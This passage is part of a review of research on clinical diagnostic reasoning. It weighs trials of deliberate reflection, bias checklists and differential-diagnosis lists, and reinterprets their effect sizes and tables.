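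Much shorter times give a purer test of intuition. Pelaccia and colleagues describe an experiment in which residents and senior physicians saw electrocardiograms and chest X-rays for 0.175 to 1 second and judged whether they were normal. They were right about 70% to 83% of the time, and longer exposures helped only a little. In a second experiment, the times ranged from 1 to 20 seconds. With more time, participants detected slightly more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed from 5 seconds upward. However, these tasks are mostly visual, and no one can take in a page of history and test results at a glance.

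### Why wrong answers take longer

In both cohorts of the 2014 trial, residents spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong than on those they got right. Critics of the advice to slow down often cite findings like this. But hard cases take longer and physicians get more of them wrong, so the time difference doesn't show that slow thinking causes errors or fails to prevent them.

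An invented example shows how this works. A resident diagnoses ten easy cases and ten hard ones:

| | Time per case | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 60 seconds | 8 | 2 |
| Hard cases | 100 seconds | 3 | 7 |

The 11 correct diagnoses took (8 × 60 + 3 × 100) / 11, or about 71 seconds on average. The nine wrong ones took (2 × 60 + 7 × 100) / 9, or about 91 seconds. The wrong diagnoses took about 20 seconds longer on average, although cases of the same difficulty all took the same time.

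Now suppose that spending 20 more seconds on each hard case lets the resident get four of them right instead of three. Correct diagnoses now take 80 seconds on average and wrong ones take 105, so the gap has widened to 25 seconds even though slowing down helped. A gap like this can therefore appear whether extra time helps, harms or makes no difference.

The gap could also arise if the best physicians are both faster and more accurate. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Justine Staal and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's errors. The 117 residents worked at two hospitals in the Netherlands and one in the United States. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones 129 (P < 0.001), so differences between residents do not fully explain the gap.

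This still leaves the difficulty of the case. Staal and colleagues adjusted for case length by shifting the times so that every case had the same average, which also removes any difficulty that all residents share. But a resident who has just spent three months on a liver ward will find a hepatitis case easier than a colleague does, and no such adjustment can remove that difference. Before they learned the right answers, residents rated the cases they had missed as more complex.

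Difficulty remains the most natural explanation for the gap. The researchers doubted that it could explain the whole gap, because residents were poor judges of their own performance. A resident's average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in average accuracy. But this figure comes from comparing residents with one another, and a resident who is overconfident in general can still know which cases are hard. The same residents were much more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones (an effect size of 0.89). A case can also slow someone down without their realising that it is hard. To learn whether more time on a given case helps, researchers have to assign the time, as Norman and colleagues did.

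Staal and colleagues also tried to induce availability bias, using new cases and the method of Mamede's *JAMA* experiment, but failed. Residents gave the misleading diagnosis about as often whether or not they had recently seen a case of that disease. The experiment had more than three times as many residents as Mamede's, so the result is some reason to doubt that one earlier case reliably biases physicians. Staal and colleagues suggest that the bias didn't appear because their cases had so many possible explanations that residents were already reasoning analytically.

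In the few cases where residents gave the misleading diagnosis after seeing a similar case, they took 115 seconds, as long as for a correct diagnosis. Other errors took 136 seconds. Only 28 residents made the first kind of error, and chance could explain the difference in time (P = 0.08). If the difference is real, it fits Croskerry's description of a bias as an error that physicians don't notice. It would also make hesitation a poor warning sign of bias, because biased physicians wouldn't hesitate.

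### Checking for bias

Someone who accepts that slowing down is not enough might still think that physicians should check for particular biases. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested this in a randomised trial. They designed a checklist called SLOW, whose letters stand for four prompts:

- *Sure?* is meant to counter overconfidence.
- *Look, lacking, link* sends the physician back to the data, to what is missing and to how the findings fit together.
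- *Opposite* asks the physician to consider that the reverse might be true.
- *Worst case* asks what the most dangerous explanation would be.

O'Sullivan and Schofield wrote ten cases, each designed to trigger a specific bias, and participants worked through them online. Half of the participants had to complete the checklist after each case. The checklist group solved an average of 2.8 cases, and the control group solved 3.1 (P = 0.49).

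O'Sullivan and Schofield recruited 300 people but could analyse only about 76, because most of the others gave up after one or two questions. They had planned for 168. Even with the smaller sample, the results exclude the improvement they had hoped for, which was ten percentage points, or one more correct diagnosis in ten cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct diagnoses to 0.45 more. The loss of three quarters of the participants is more worrying than the sample size, because people who finish ten difficult cases for no reward may not be typical.

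The checklist also didn't measurably slow people down. Those who used it took about 25 minutes in total and the others about 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the prompts. If so, we learn little from the trial about what happens when physicians seriously examine their thinking, though it does suggest that they will click through a compulsory form without doing so.

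The researchers also asked 20 doctors and students to think aloud while they solved the cases. Most of them used the checklist and liked it, and some went back and saw the problem differently. Their experience is a reason to be cautious about judging such tools by how helpful they feel.

The 2017 reviewers found the same lack of effect in other studies. In two experiments, medical students on an emergency medicine rotation learned to recognise biases and then made as many errors as before. Another study compared two checklists. A list of general questions, such as whether the physician had considered the flaws of intuitive thinking, brought no significant benefit, but a list of 25 diseases that could explain the case improved accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for the knowledge view, because both groups had a reason to stop and think but only one received medical content. However,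 the test favours the knowledge view, since a list of possible diseases may simply contain the answer.

There is also some evidence for bias training. The 2026 teaching guide cites a study in which final-year students who had learned about common biases did significantly better than a control group on five cases. However, the cases contained the kinds of bias the students had been taught to look for, and the study was a quasi-experiment, so the researchers did not fully randomise the groups. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) defends such courses by arguing that the studies so far have mixed results and weak methods. That is a fair reason to keep an open mind about the courses, but it does little to justify requiring every resident to take one.

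### Knowing what separates similar diseases

If knowledge matters this much, it should protect physicians even when something pushes them towards the wrong disease. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues tested this in a 2020 experiment with 62 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged the diagnoses given for several cases. For one group these included hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, and for the other a heart attack and a brain disorder caused by vitamin deficiency. Both groups then diagnosed the same eight new cases. Four resembled the diseases the first group had seen and four resembled those the second group had seen, but the correct diagnosis was always a different disease.

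Finally, the residents took a quick test of knowledge. The name of a disease appeared on a screen, followed by 24 findings one at a time, and the residents had up to two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. The researchers scored only the answers on discriminating features, which are findings that help distinguish the disease from similar ones. They then split the residents into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves.

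The table shows how often, on average, residents gave the misleading diagnosis in four cases:

| | Lower knowledge | Higher knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the similar disease | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Without seeing it | 0.61 | 0.52 |

After seeing the similar disease, the less knowledgeable half of the residents gave the misleading diagnosis almost three times as often as the more knowledgeable half (P = 0.001). Without that exposure, the two halves hardly differed. Both halves took the same time, about 80 seconds per case, so the more knowledgeable residents did not resist the bias by thinking for longer.

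The result is not clear-cut. Among residents with less knowledge, exposure raised the number of these errors by 0.35, which just misses statistical significance (P = 0.06). Among those with more knowledge, it lowered the number by 0.16, a drop that nobody had predicted and that may be due to chance. The interaction effect, which is the difference between these two changes, is about 0.51, and almost a third of it comes from the unexplained drop. Across all 62 residents, exposure made no significant difference.

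Mamede and colleagues also assigned only the exposure at random and simply measured knowledge, so the residents who scored well may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. The higher- and lower-scoring halves did report similar years of practice and similar experience with the diseases in question. In a companion experiment, the researchers instead taught physicians about discriminating features and found that this made them less susceptible to availability bias.

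Residents in both halves spent about four seconds longer on cases that resembled a disease they had just seen, which doesn't clearly support either view. They may have sensed that something was wrong, but if so, only those who knew the distinguishing features could act on that suspicion.

### Where the two sides agree

Mamede co-wrote both of Croskerry's 2013 articles and the 2017 review that rejects much of what they recommend. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the reviewers distinguished deliberate reflection from telling physicians to be careful. They thought telling physicians to be careful had little effect, but they classed deliberate reflection as a way of using knowledge. Its procedure never requires the physician to name a bias.

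The reviewers concluded that reflection helps fairly consistently when the physician has the relevant knowledge and has not already used it. They cited the 2010 Rotterdam experiment, in which conscious thought helped doctors with complex cases and students with simple ones. They also admitted that treating bias and lack of knowledge as competing explanations was artificial, since both probably contribute to errors.

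Norman has since taken a firmer position, arguing with Pelaccia and colleagues in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024) that errors in both fast and slow reasoning come from a lack of access to the right knowledge. A lack of access can include failing to recall something one knows. For example, a resident might know a disease well, fail to think of it because another comes to mind first, and then find it on reflection. Norman could call this a lack of access, and Croskerry could call it bias. They would be describing the same event, so no experiment on accuracy could decide between them.

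Pelaccia and colleagues disagree with Mamede and Schmidt about what to teach. Pelaccia's group advises against teaching general reasoning strategies to emergency medicine residents, and would rather have them compare many cases that share a symptom but have different causes. In one experiment, students who learned to read electrocardiograms from such a mixture were about 50% more accurate on new ones. Mamede and Schmidt also want physicians to learn what separates similar diseases, but think physicians who have this knowledge will sometimes need a procedure to make them use it.

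## How large the benefit is and whether it depends on difficulty

Most experiments on reflection involve fewer than a hundred people, so chance can easily exaggerate or hide a benefit. Three teams have therefore pooled the results in systematic reviews, which collect every study that meets criteria set in advance. All three found that structured help with reasoning improves diagnosis on average, but their estimates of the effect size range from 0.20 to 0.38.

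### Three systematic reviews

Psychologist Kathryn Lambe and her colleagues published the first review in 2016. A version in her doctoral thesis, *Dual Process Interventions for Diagnostic Reasoning Among Medical Students and Junior Doctors* (Lambe, 2018), covers 28 studies of checklists, courses on bias and other aids. Guided reflection, her term for procedures like deliberate reflection, was the most consistently successful. All five studies of it found some benefit, and the pooled effect size was 0.365 (95% CI 0.175 to 0.554).

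This estimate depends on which studies count as guided reflection. Lambe classified a similar procedure, called directed search, separately, and the larger of the two experiments on it found no benefit among 393 clinicians. The five guided reflection studies had 345 participants in total, so including that experiment would probably have lowered the average.

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies from 2000 to 2016 with 4,380 medical professionals. Because of methodological problems, they could pool results only for reflection. The effect size for guided reflection was 0.38 (0.23 to 0.52). This is almost the same as Lambe's figure, but the two reviews cover much of the same research, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

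The most recent of the three gives the lowest estimate. In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) pooled 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. They included any reasoning tool a doctor could use while diagnosing, and searched for studies up to October 2021. Results varied widely, with an estimated 70% of the variation between studies due to real differences rather than chance (I² = 70%). I² fell to 38% when they removed three studies that had trained participants with the tool before testing them. The effect size for the remaining 26 studies was 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29).

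The figures differ partly because Prakash and colleagues' 0.38 is for guided reflection, while Staal and colleagues' 0.20 is an average over all kinds of tools, some of which may do little. Staal and colleagues also tried to separate tools for use at work from tools for teaching, which earlier estimates had mixed together. Their search extended about five years later, so it could include newer experiments with disappointing results. The confidence intervals overlap between 0.23 and 0.29, so the reviews don't clearly contradict each other.

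The higher figure is more relevant to deliberate reflection, but it depends more on studies by the people who designed the procedure, Mamede and Schmidt. They worked on four of the five studies in Lambe's guided reflection group, and Lambe wrote that replication by new teams would greatly increase her confidence. She did not think publication bias was a problem, because many of the 28 studies reported non-significant results. This is weak evidence, since other null results may have gone unpublished and she ran no formal test.

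### What the effect sizes mean in diagnoses

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.2 means the average doctor using the tool does better than about 58% of doctors without it, compared with 50% if the tool had no effect. For an effect size of 0.38, the figure is about 65%.

Converting these effect sizes into diagnoses requires a standard deviation, which was about 25 percentage points in a 2018 trial with medical students. With that spread, an effect size of 0.2 is a gain of 5 points, or one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases. An effect size of 0.38 is a gain of 9.5 points, or one more in every 10 or 11.

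But the conversion depends on how many cases each participant diagnoses. The students in that trial had only four, so luck strongly affected their scores. If every student had the same 47% chance of getting each case right, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points on four cases and about 12.5 on 16. A tool that adds 5 points would have an effect size of 0.2 in the shorter test and 0.4 in the longer one, although it helps equally in both. Pooled effect sizes are therefore only a rough guide to how many errors a tool prevents.

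Staal and colleagues call their result small but clinically important. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 would matter if the disease were serious and treatable. But effect sizes for accuracy give all errors equal weight, whether the physician missed a stroke or confused two infections that need the same antibiotic.

### Complex cases and room for improvement

If complexity decides whether reflection helps, it should also explain some of the variation between studies. Staal and colleagues looked for factors associated with larger improvements and found no significant differences between subgroups, which is only weak evidence against the complexity claim.

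One reason is that comparisons between subgroups are imprecise. Suppose we split the 26 studies into two equally informative halves, one with harder cases and one with easier cases. Judging from the width of the overall confidence interval, their average effects would have to differ by about 0.19 to reach statistical significance. The tools could have more than twice as large an effect on the harder cases (0.28 versus 0.12), and the comparison would probably miss the difference. Researchers also choose their own cases, so one team's simple cases may be as hard as another team's complex ones.

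Experiments that give the same people both simple and complex cases avoid this second problem. The main one is still the 2008 experiment by Mamede and colleagues, in which the interaction between reflection and case complexity only just reached significance. In the later experiment with disruptive patients, the gain from reflection did not depend on complexity.

Even a reliable interaction would not show that reflection works differently on complex cases. Suppose reflection corrects one in five wrong diagnoses, in simple and complex cases alike, and never changes a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Physicians who get 90% of simple cases right would improve to 92%, and those who get 40% of complex cases right would improve to 52%. The gains are 2 points and 12 points, although reflection corrects the same share of errors in both. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, because scores near the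 maximum have little room to rise.

Mamede and Schmidt partly accept this explanation, since they expect reflection to help little when quick diagnoses are almost all correct. Under either explanation, reflecting on simple cases is a poor use of a busy physician's time. But if the ceiling effect explains the whole pattern, reflection should help with any case that physicians often get wrong, whether or not the case is complex.

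The benefit of reflection probably doesn't depend on difficulty alone, because physicians get cases wrong for different reasons. The disease may be a rare one they never learned about, a common disease may have unusual symptoms, or a detail such as an irrelevant drug may mislead them. A second look at the findings could help with unusual symptoms or a misleading detail, but not with a disease the physician doesn't know. Reflection could therefore help much more in one set of cases than in another with the same average accuracy.

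Mamede and Schmidt also describe a large study of residents taking the certification examination of the American Board of Internal Medicine. On complex cases, residents who spent more time on an answer were more often right. Faster answers were more often right only when weaker residents answered simple cases, while the most able residents benefited from reflection on both simple and complex cases. The residents chose how long to spend on each question, so the extra time may not have caused the difference in accuracy. But people usually spend longer on questions they can't answer, which would tend to hide a benefit of extra time. The results suggest that the benefit depends on the resident's ability as well as the case's complexity.

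### Doctors and students with the same cases

The 2010 Rotterdam experiment allows a more direct comparison, because residents and students diagnosed the same cases. They made each diagnosis in one of three ways: immediately, after conscious thought that followed the reflection procedure, or after solving anagrams, which kept them from thinking about the patient. Mamede and Schmidt point out that the simple cases were simple for residents, so students could still find them hard.

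Conscious thought helped the residents only on complex cases. The published accounts of the students' results conflict:

| Account | Students on simple cases | Students on complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the 2010 paper | Did better after distraction | Thinking did not help |
| Mamede and Schmidt's 2017 review | Not discussed | Gained nothing from reflection |
| Mamede and Schmidt's 2023 review | Benefited substantially from reflection | Did worse with reflection than with a quick diagnosis |

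Both accounts of simple cases may be true. Students may have done better after any delay than when they answered at once, whether they spent the delay thinking or solving anagrams. If so, the improvement was not all due to reflection.

According to all three accounts, reflection did not help students on complex cases. Only the 2023 review presents it as harmful, and the abstract does not mention any harm, so it is safer to conclude that students gained nothing.

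Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015) pooled the experiments on medical decisions in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* and found no overall advantage for distraction (P = 0.73), despite its apparent benefit. They also noted that conscious deliberation was not consistently better than the alternatives. In one of the experiments, family physicians could think for as long as they liked before answering, but half took seven seconds or less, so giving people time to think evidently does not ensure that they reflect.

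### A trial in which students did not benefit

Lambe, David Hevey and Brendan Kelly of Trinity College Dublin recruited 186 fourth- and fifth-year students for *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018). Each student had up to an hour to diagnose four written cases, one each of appendicitis, amoebic liver infection, colon cancer and Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disease).

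The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. A control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other two groups did the same and then filled in a reflection table with either two or six alternative diagnoses. The researchers wanted to know whether the shorter table would work as well. They also worried that students who struggled to think of six alternatives might conclude that their first diagnosis must be right. Confidence hardly changed in either reflection group, so the results did not support this worry.

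The table shows the average share of cases for which students gave the correct diagnosis:

| | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Correct disease anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Short reflection | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Long reflection | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The final diagnoses did not differ significantly between the three groups. We estimate from the published averages that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two reflection groups combined and the control group runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 2. A gain of 5 points is therefore unlikely for students like these on these cases, but four cases are too few to represent medicine in general.

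Students seldom changed their diagnoses after reflecting. They changed 70, or 17% of the total, switching from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 30 cases and from the right diagnosis to a wrong one in 40. The difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that reflection did harm, but it did not help these students tell a good first diagnosis from a bad one.

The last column of the table suggests why. Students who reflected wrote down the correct disease in about 70% of cases but chose it in only about 41%. This fits the idea that physicians need to know which findings separate similar diseases. The column doesn't show that reflection brought the right disease to mind, because students in the control group could list only one diagnosis and might also have named the right one if asked for alternatives.

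One explanation Lambe and colleagues offer for the lack of benefit is that students may already reason analytically, because they have seen too few patients to recognise diseases at a glance. Their "first impressions" would then already come from careful thought, which filling in the table would only repeat. This is plausible, particularly as nobody rushed them. In Mamede and Schmidt's experiments, participants usually had to give the first diagnosis as fast as they could, which leaves more errors for reflection to correct.

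The other explanation is that the cases were hard but not complex, since none of the patients had a second disease. This is less convincing because it changes the meaning of "complex". By Mamede and colleagues' standard the cases were complex, since students got more than half of them wrong. The researchers also mention that the cases may have been too hard for students to benefit from reflection, which is closer to Mamede and Schmidt's own view.

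Comparing the two versions gives no reason to prefer a longer list, but it was a weak test. Students in the long group came up with three alternatives on average instead of six, and both groups had the same amount of time.

### Difficulty relative to knowledge

In their 2023 review, Mamede and Schmidt refine the complexity claim, saying that reflection helps when a problem is hard for the person solving it but they still have the knowledge to solve it. This would explain why residents in the Rotterdam experiment benefited on complex cases but students did not.

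It also means that students should benefit from reflection when the cases suit them, and sometimes they do. Lambe's review includes an experiment by Myung and colleagues, a team separate from Mamede and Schmidt's, in which 145 fourth-year students diagnosed four cases from a structured clinical examination. The 65 who followed a reflection procedure did significantly better than the 80 who received no instructions.

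The 2018 trial is harder to explain. If we measure difficulty by how often people's first diagnoses are right, its cases were about as hard for the students as the cases in several successful experiments were for residents:

| Experiment | Participants | First diagnosis correct | Correct after reflection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability bias, look-alike cases (2010) | Second-year residents | 39% | 51% | +12 |
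| Availability bias, look-alike cases (2010) | First-year residents | 51% | 58% | +7 |
| Wikipedia entry, look-alike cases (2014) | Residents | 56% | 71% | +15 |
| Disruptive and neutral patients (2017) | Family practice residents | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| Short reflection (2018) | Students | 49% | 42% | −7 |
| Long reflection (2018) | Students | 45% | 41% | −4 |

Residents whose first diagnoses were right 39% to 60% of the time gained 7 to 15 points from reflection. The students started within that range and gained nothing. So the accuracy of first diagnoses does not predict who will benefit.

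Differences in knowledge might explain why some experiments found gains and others found losses. A student may miss as many cases as a resident who reads them hurriedly, but the resident may know the diseases well, while the student may not know what distinguishes them from similar ones. But the experiments also differ in their cases, time limits and the people who ran them. All the gains in the table come from Mamede and Schmidt's group, and the losses come from an independent team. We can't tell from these results alone which difference matters.

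A better experiment would test what participants know about each disease before they diagnose anything, then assign reflection at random. If Mamede and Schmidt are right, reflection should help people who know the distinguishing features but miss the diagnosis at first, and do nothing for people who don't know them. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues came close to this design in 2020 with their rapid test of distinguishing features, but they gave it after the cases and did not ask anyone to reflect.

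### What written cases leave out

Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers have tested deliberate reflection only with vignettes. They and Lambe cite evidence that physicians who do well on vignettes also tend to do well in practice. That makes vignettes a reasonable way to compare physicians, but it doesn't show that a procedure which improves answers on vignettes will improve patient care.

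The biggest omission in experiments with vignettes is the search for information. A vignette includes the decisive finding even if the physician suspects the wrong disease, so the physician can notice it on a second reading. In a clinic, a physician's early guesses determine which questions they ask. Someone who suspects a muscle problem from a cholesterol drug may never ask about the symptoms of an overactive thyroid, and would then have no answers about them to reconsider. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the benefit of reflection.

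Experiments with vignettes could also underestimate the benefit of reflection. The procedure asks physicians to list findings that should be present but are not. With a real patient, they could then look for those findings, which a vignette doesn't allow. They also wouldn't have to settle on one disease straight away. In the 2018 trial, students who named the right disease and rejected it got no credit in the main analysis. In a hospital, having that disease on the list might be enough for someone to order the test that confirms it.

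But Lambe, Hevey and Kelly point out that more reflection may lead to more testing, and so to false alarms, delays, and diagnoses of conditions that would never have harmed the patient. Reflecting on one patient also leaves less time for others, whereas participants in an experiment have no other patients waiting. Their mistakes also hurt nobody, so some may read a case less carefully at first than they would with a real patient, leaving more errors for reflection to correct.

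The time reflection takes per extra correct diagnosis depends heavily on which cases it is used for. As an invented example, suppose a physician sees 20 patients a day, one of whom is a hard case, and reflection takes four minutes per patient. Suppose also that it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 12 percentage points in the hard case and does nothing for the others. The physician would then make one extra correct diagnosis about every eight days. Each would take about 11 hours of reflection if the physician reflected on every patient, but only about half an hour if the physician could identify the hard cases and reflect only on those.

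There is little evidence from actual practice. Only one of the 28 studies in Lambe's review took place in a hospital. It tested checklists during physicians' shifts and found that physicians considered slightly more possible diagnoses with a checklist, but the difference could be due to chance. Staal and colleagues concluded in 2022 that hospitals could use reasoning tools routinely, but also called for more evaluations in practice. A year later, Mamede and Schmidt were more cautious. They recommended deliberate reflection for teaching, but thought more research was needed before recommending it for regular clinical work. Their caution seems right, because the experiments didn't measure how much time reflection takes from other patients or what happens to patients after the diagnosis.

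## Whether the steps matter or only the second look

In Mamede and Schmidt's early experiments, deliberate reflection took physicians five to seven minutes per case, which is more than many doctors could spare and perhaps more than they need. The procedure makes a physician go back to the case, spend longer on it, look for findings that don't fit, and think of other diseases. An experiment that compares the whole procedure with a quick answer can't show which of these helps. Some researchers have therefore changed the order of the steps, left some out, or given physicians a checklist instead.

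### Naming the rivals first

In 2013, Ilgen and colleagues published one of the largest trials of a procedure like deliberate reflection, a directed-search experiment with 393 medical students, trainees and faculty physicians. Some participants gave their first impression of each vignette. The others summarised the case, listed the three most likely diagnoses, wrote down which findings did and didn't fit each one, and then chose one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods (F(1,379) = 2.44, P = 0.12).

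The trial could detect other influences on accuracy, such as experience. Judging from the published F values, experience accounted for about 17% of the variation that remained after allowing for the other factors, while the instructions accounted for less than 1%. The directed search might still have had a small effect.

Mamede and Schmidt replied in a 2014 letter, *Reflection in diagnostic reasoning*, that the directed search was a different procedure from deliberate reflection. In deliberate reflection, physicians test one diagnosis against the case, and the findings that don't fit may suggest another. Participants in the directed search named all the alternative diagnoses before weighing the evidence, which Mamede and Schmidt think leaves little room for unexpected ideas.

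The two procedures have different instructions, but physicians may have followed them in similar ways. Physicians usually form a hypothesis early, so those who had to name three diagnoses probably began with their first impression. They then had to compare it with the findings, much as in deliberate reflection. Ilgen's team had also found a benefit in an earlier experiment with the same basic design. They suggested that slight differences in method had led the earlier participants to use the search mainly to check a diagnosis they had already reached. This agrees with Mamede and Schmidt's view, but it is another explanation offered after the result was known.

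The reply would be more convincing if it predicted results nobody had seen yet. It implies that people who test their own first diagnosis, in the right order, should improve. The students in Lambe, Hevey and Kelly's 2018 trial did this and did not improve. Mamede and Schmidt can answer that those students knew too little, but they can't easily say the same of the faculty physicians in the directed-search trial, so they need a separate explanation for that failure.

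### Instructions before a diagnosis

The best support for putting the diagnosis first comes from the experiments with ECGs. Listing features first had not helped students, but Mamede and Schmidt's 2017 review describes two of these experiments that also tested the reverse order. Students who named a disease by similarity and then checked it against the list of features were more accurate than those who listed features first or relied on similarity alone.

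Students who listed features first and students who checked a diagnosis afterwards had the same kind of list, so the order seems to have mattered. But these students had only just learned the diseases, and it isn't clear that physicians who already know what to look for would benefit in the same way.

General advice before a case, as in Norman and colleagues' 2014 trial, has also helped little. In another experiment, researchers warned physicians that a case might contain misleading information, but this didn't help. A physician who hears such a warning still doesn't know which detail to distrust.

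Mamede and Schmidt argue that physicians need a hypothesis before they can interpret findings, but they also objected to the directed search on the grounds that new hypotheses should come from the findings. They can reconcile these views by saying that physicians should start with one hypothesis, test it, and use the findings that don't fit to form the next. But this position lets them dismiss any failed procedure that departs from that order. It also implies that looking for contradictory evidence should help more than simply rereading the case, which they could test.

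### Four ways of returning to a case

Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020), in *Think Twice*, tested that prediction in Bern, Switzerland. They recruited physicians who had just taken the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine and had about five years of clinical practice on average. The 167 who completed the study each diagnosed eight difficult vignettes as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. After each diagnosis they saw the same case again and gave a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four instructions for this second look:

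- give a final diagnosis, with no further guidance
- first write down the findings that support the initial diagnosis
- first write down the findings that contradict it
- first write down both

Two internists who didn't know which instructions a physician had received scored each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores:

| Second look | Physicians | Initial score | Final score | Gain | Time on second look |
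|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 45 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 79 seconds |
| Supporting findings | 42 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 108 seconds |
| Contradicting findings | 41 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 117 seconds |
| Both | 39 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 129 seconds |
| All physicians | 167 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 108 seconds |

Overall accuracy rose significantly (P < 0.001). The gains did not differ significantly between the groups (F(3,163) = 1.80, P = 0.15), and Mamede and colleagues concluded that returning to the case was enough to improve accuracy. They had expected searching for evidence, particularly contradictory evidence, to increase the gains, but the physicians who looked only for supporting findings gained the most, although this may be due to chance.

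The data are too weak to conclude that a plain second look is enough. A P value of 0.15 means that if all four instructions worked equally well, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The instructions may still differ in how well they work, because a study with small groups can easily miss a real difference.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in these gains. The F value for the overall improvement was 31.29, so the average gain was √31.29, or about 5.6, standard errors above zero. This implies that individual physicians' gains had a standard deviation of about 0.11. For the 45 physicians without instructions, the 95% confidence interval would then run from a loss of about 0.01 to a gain of about 0.05, so there is no firm evidence that this group improved.

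The other three groups together gained about 0.057, or 0.037 more than the group without instructions. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about zero to 0.07, so the search for evidence may have contributed anything from none to most of the improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 between two groups, the study would have needed nearly 120 physicians in each, about three times as many as it had.

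Another gap in the design is that every physician returned to every case, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from that of more time or a second chance to answer. A fifth group could have done something else for two minutes and then given a final diagnosis without seeing the case again. Some of these physicians might still have corrected a hasty slip or remembered a disease they had overlooked. A sixth group could have had four minutes from the start, about as long as the others spent on both readings. Physicians who took longer over their initial diagnoses did tend to be more accurate (r = 0.23, P = 0.004), but they may simply have been more careful.

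Other experiments fill part of this gap. In the experiment with the heart and lung simulator, a second chance to answer was not enough without a second examination. Costa Filho and colleagues found that reflection improved students' diagnoses of skin lesions, but their control group did a crossword, so no group looked again without reflecting.

The evidence on a plain second look is mixed. According to Mamede and Schmidt's 2017 review, dermatologists improved by about 10% when researchers asked them to reconsider each diagnosis. But physicians who checked their reading of an ECG improved only when they used a list of key features. Physicians who could choose whether to take a second look seldom did.

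### How much of the procedure the Bern trial tested

In 2023, Mamede and Schmidt cited the Bern trial as evidence that a second pass through a case improves diagnosis as much as deliberate reflection does. But nobody in the trial carried out the full procedure. Even the group with the most instructions didn't have to list findings that should have been present or propose another disease and test it.

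Mamede and colleagues similarly thought in 2020 that the missing steps might explain why accuracy rose by only 22% in relative terms, compared with 40% or more in earlier experiments. The gap looks wider if we count the errors physicians corrected minus any new ones they made. The net reduction was about 6% of the initial errors in Bern, compared with about 20% in the experiment with disruptive patients and 34% in the Wikipedia experiment, where residents followed the full procedure.

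The full procedure may therefore do more than a brief review, but the comparison is between different physicians and different cases. The Bern cases may also have been too hard. The researchers chose vignettes with average scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 in earlier studies, and these physicians, who may have been tired after their exam, scored 0.22. If they didn't know the diseases well enough, a longer procedure would not have helped them much either.

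### Checklists of diseases and checklists of reasoning

Checklists are another way to make physicians reconsider a case. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes content checklists, which list possible diseases or features to examine, from process checklists, which prompt physicians to think about how they are reasoning. It considers content checklists more promising but says the evidence is thin. SLOW, which brought no benefit in O'Sullivan and Schofield's trial, is a process checklist.

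Process checklists often include the question "What else can it be?" AHRQ points out that clinicians answering it have to judge their own work without any hint of what they missed. A physician who didn't think of the right disease at first may not think of it on a second look.

*Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 checklists. Those that told physicians to do something, such as take a history or measure the intervals on an ECG, reduced errors in five of seven studies. Those aimed at physicians' thinking reduced them in four of ten. This fits AHRQ's view only loosely, because the review counted lists of possible diseases as aids to thinking. Some checklists belonged to both groups, and with so few studies the difference could easily be due to chance.

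Several experiments found that a content checklist, which lists ECG features, reduced errors, but a later one found no significant improvement with either a content or a process checklist. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (2026), primary care paediatricians who used a checklist were no better at detecting ECG abnormalities linked to sudden death. One explanation the researchers offer is that a list of features can't make up for a lack of expertise in reading them.

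A list of diseases may help because it makes people think more broadly, or because it contains the answer. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. In their experiment, 90 fourth-year students in Berlin used a computer to diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness. The students watched a short video of an actor playing each patient and chose from 30 tests. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also wrote down and ranked every disease they considered. A third group did the same with a list of 17 possible diseases. The list included the correct disease for only half of the cases, and the researchers warned this group that it might be missing.

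| | Right disease among those the student wrote down | Final diagnosis correct | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | Not asked | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Asked to write down alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Given a list without the right disease | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| Given a list with the right disease | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

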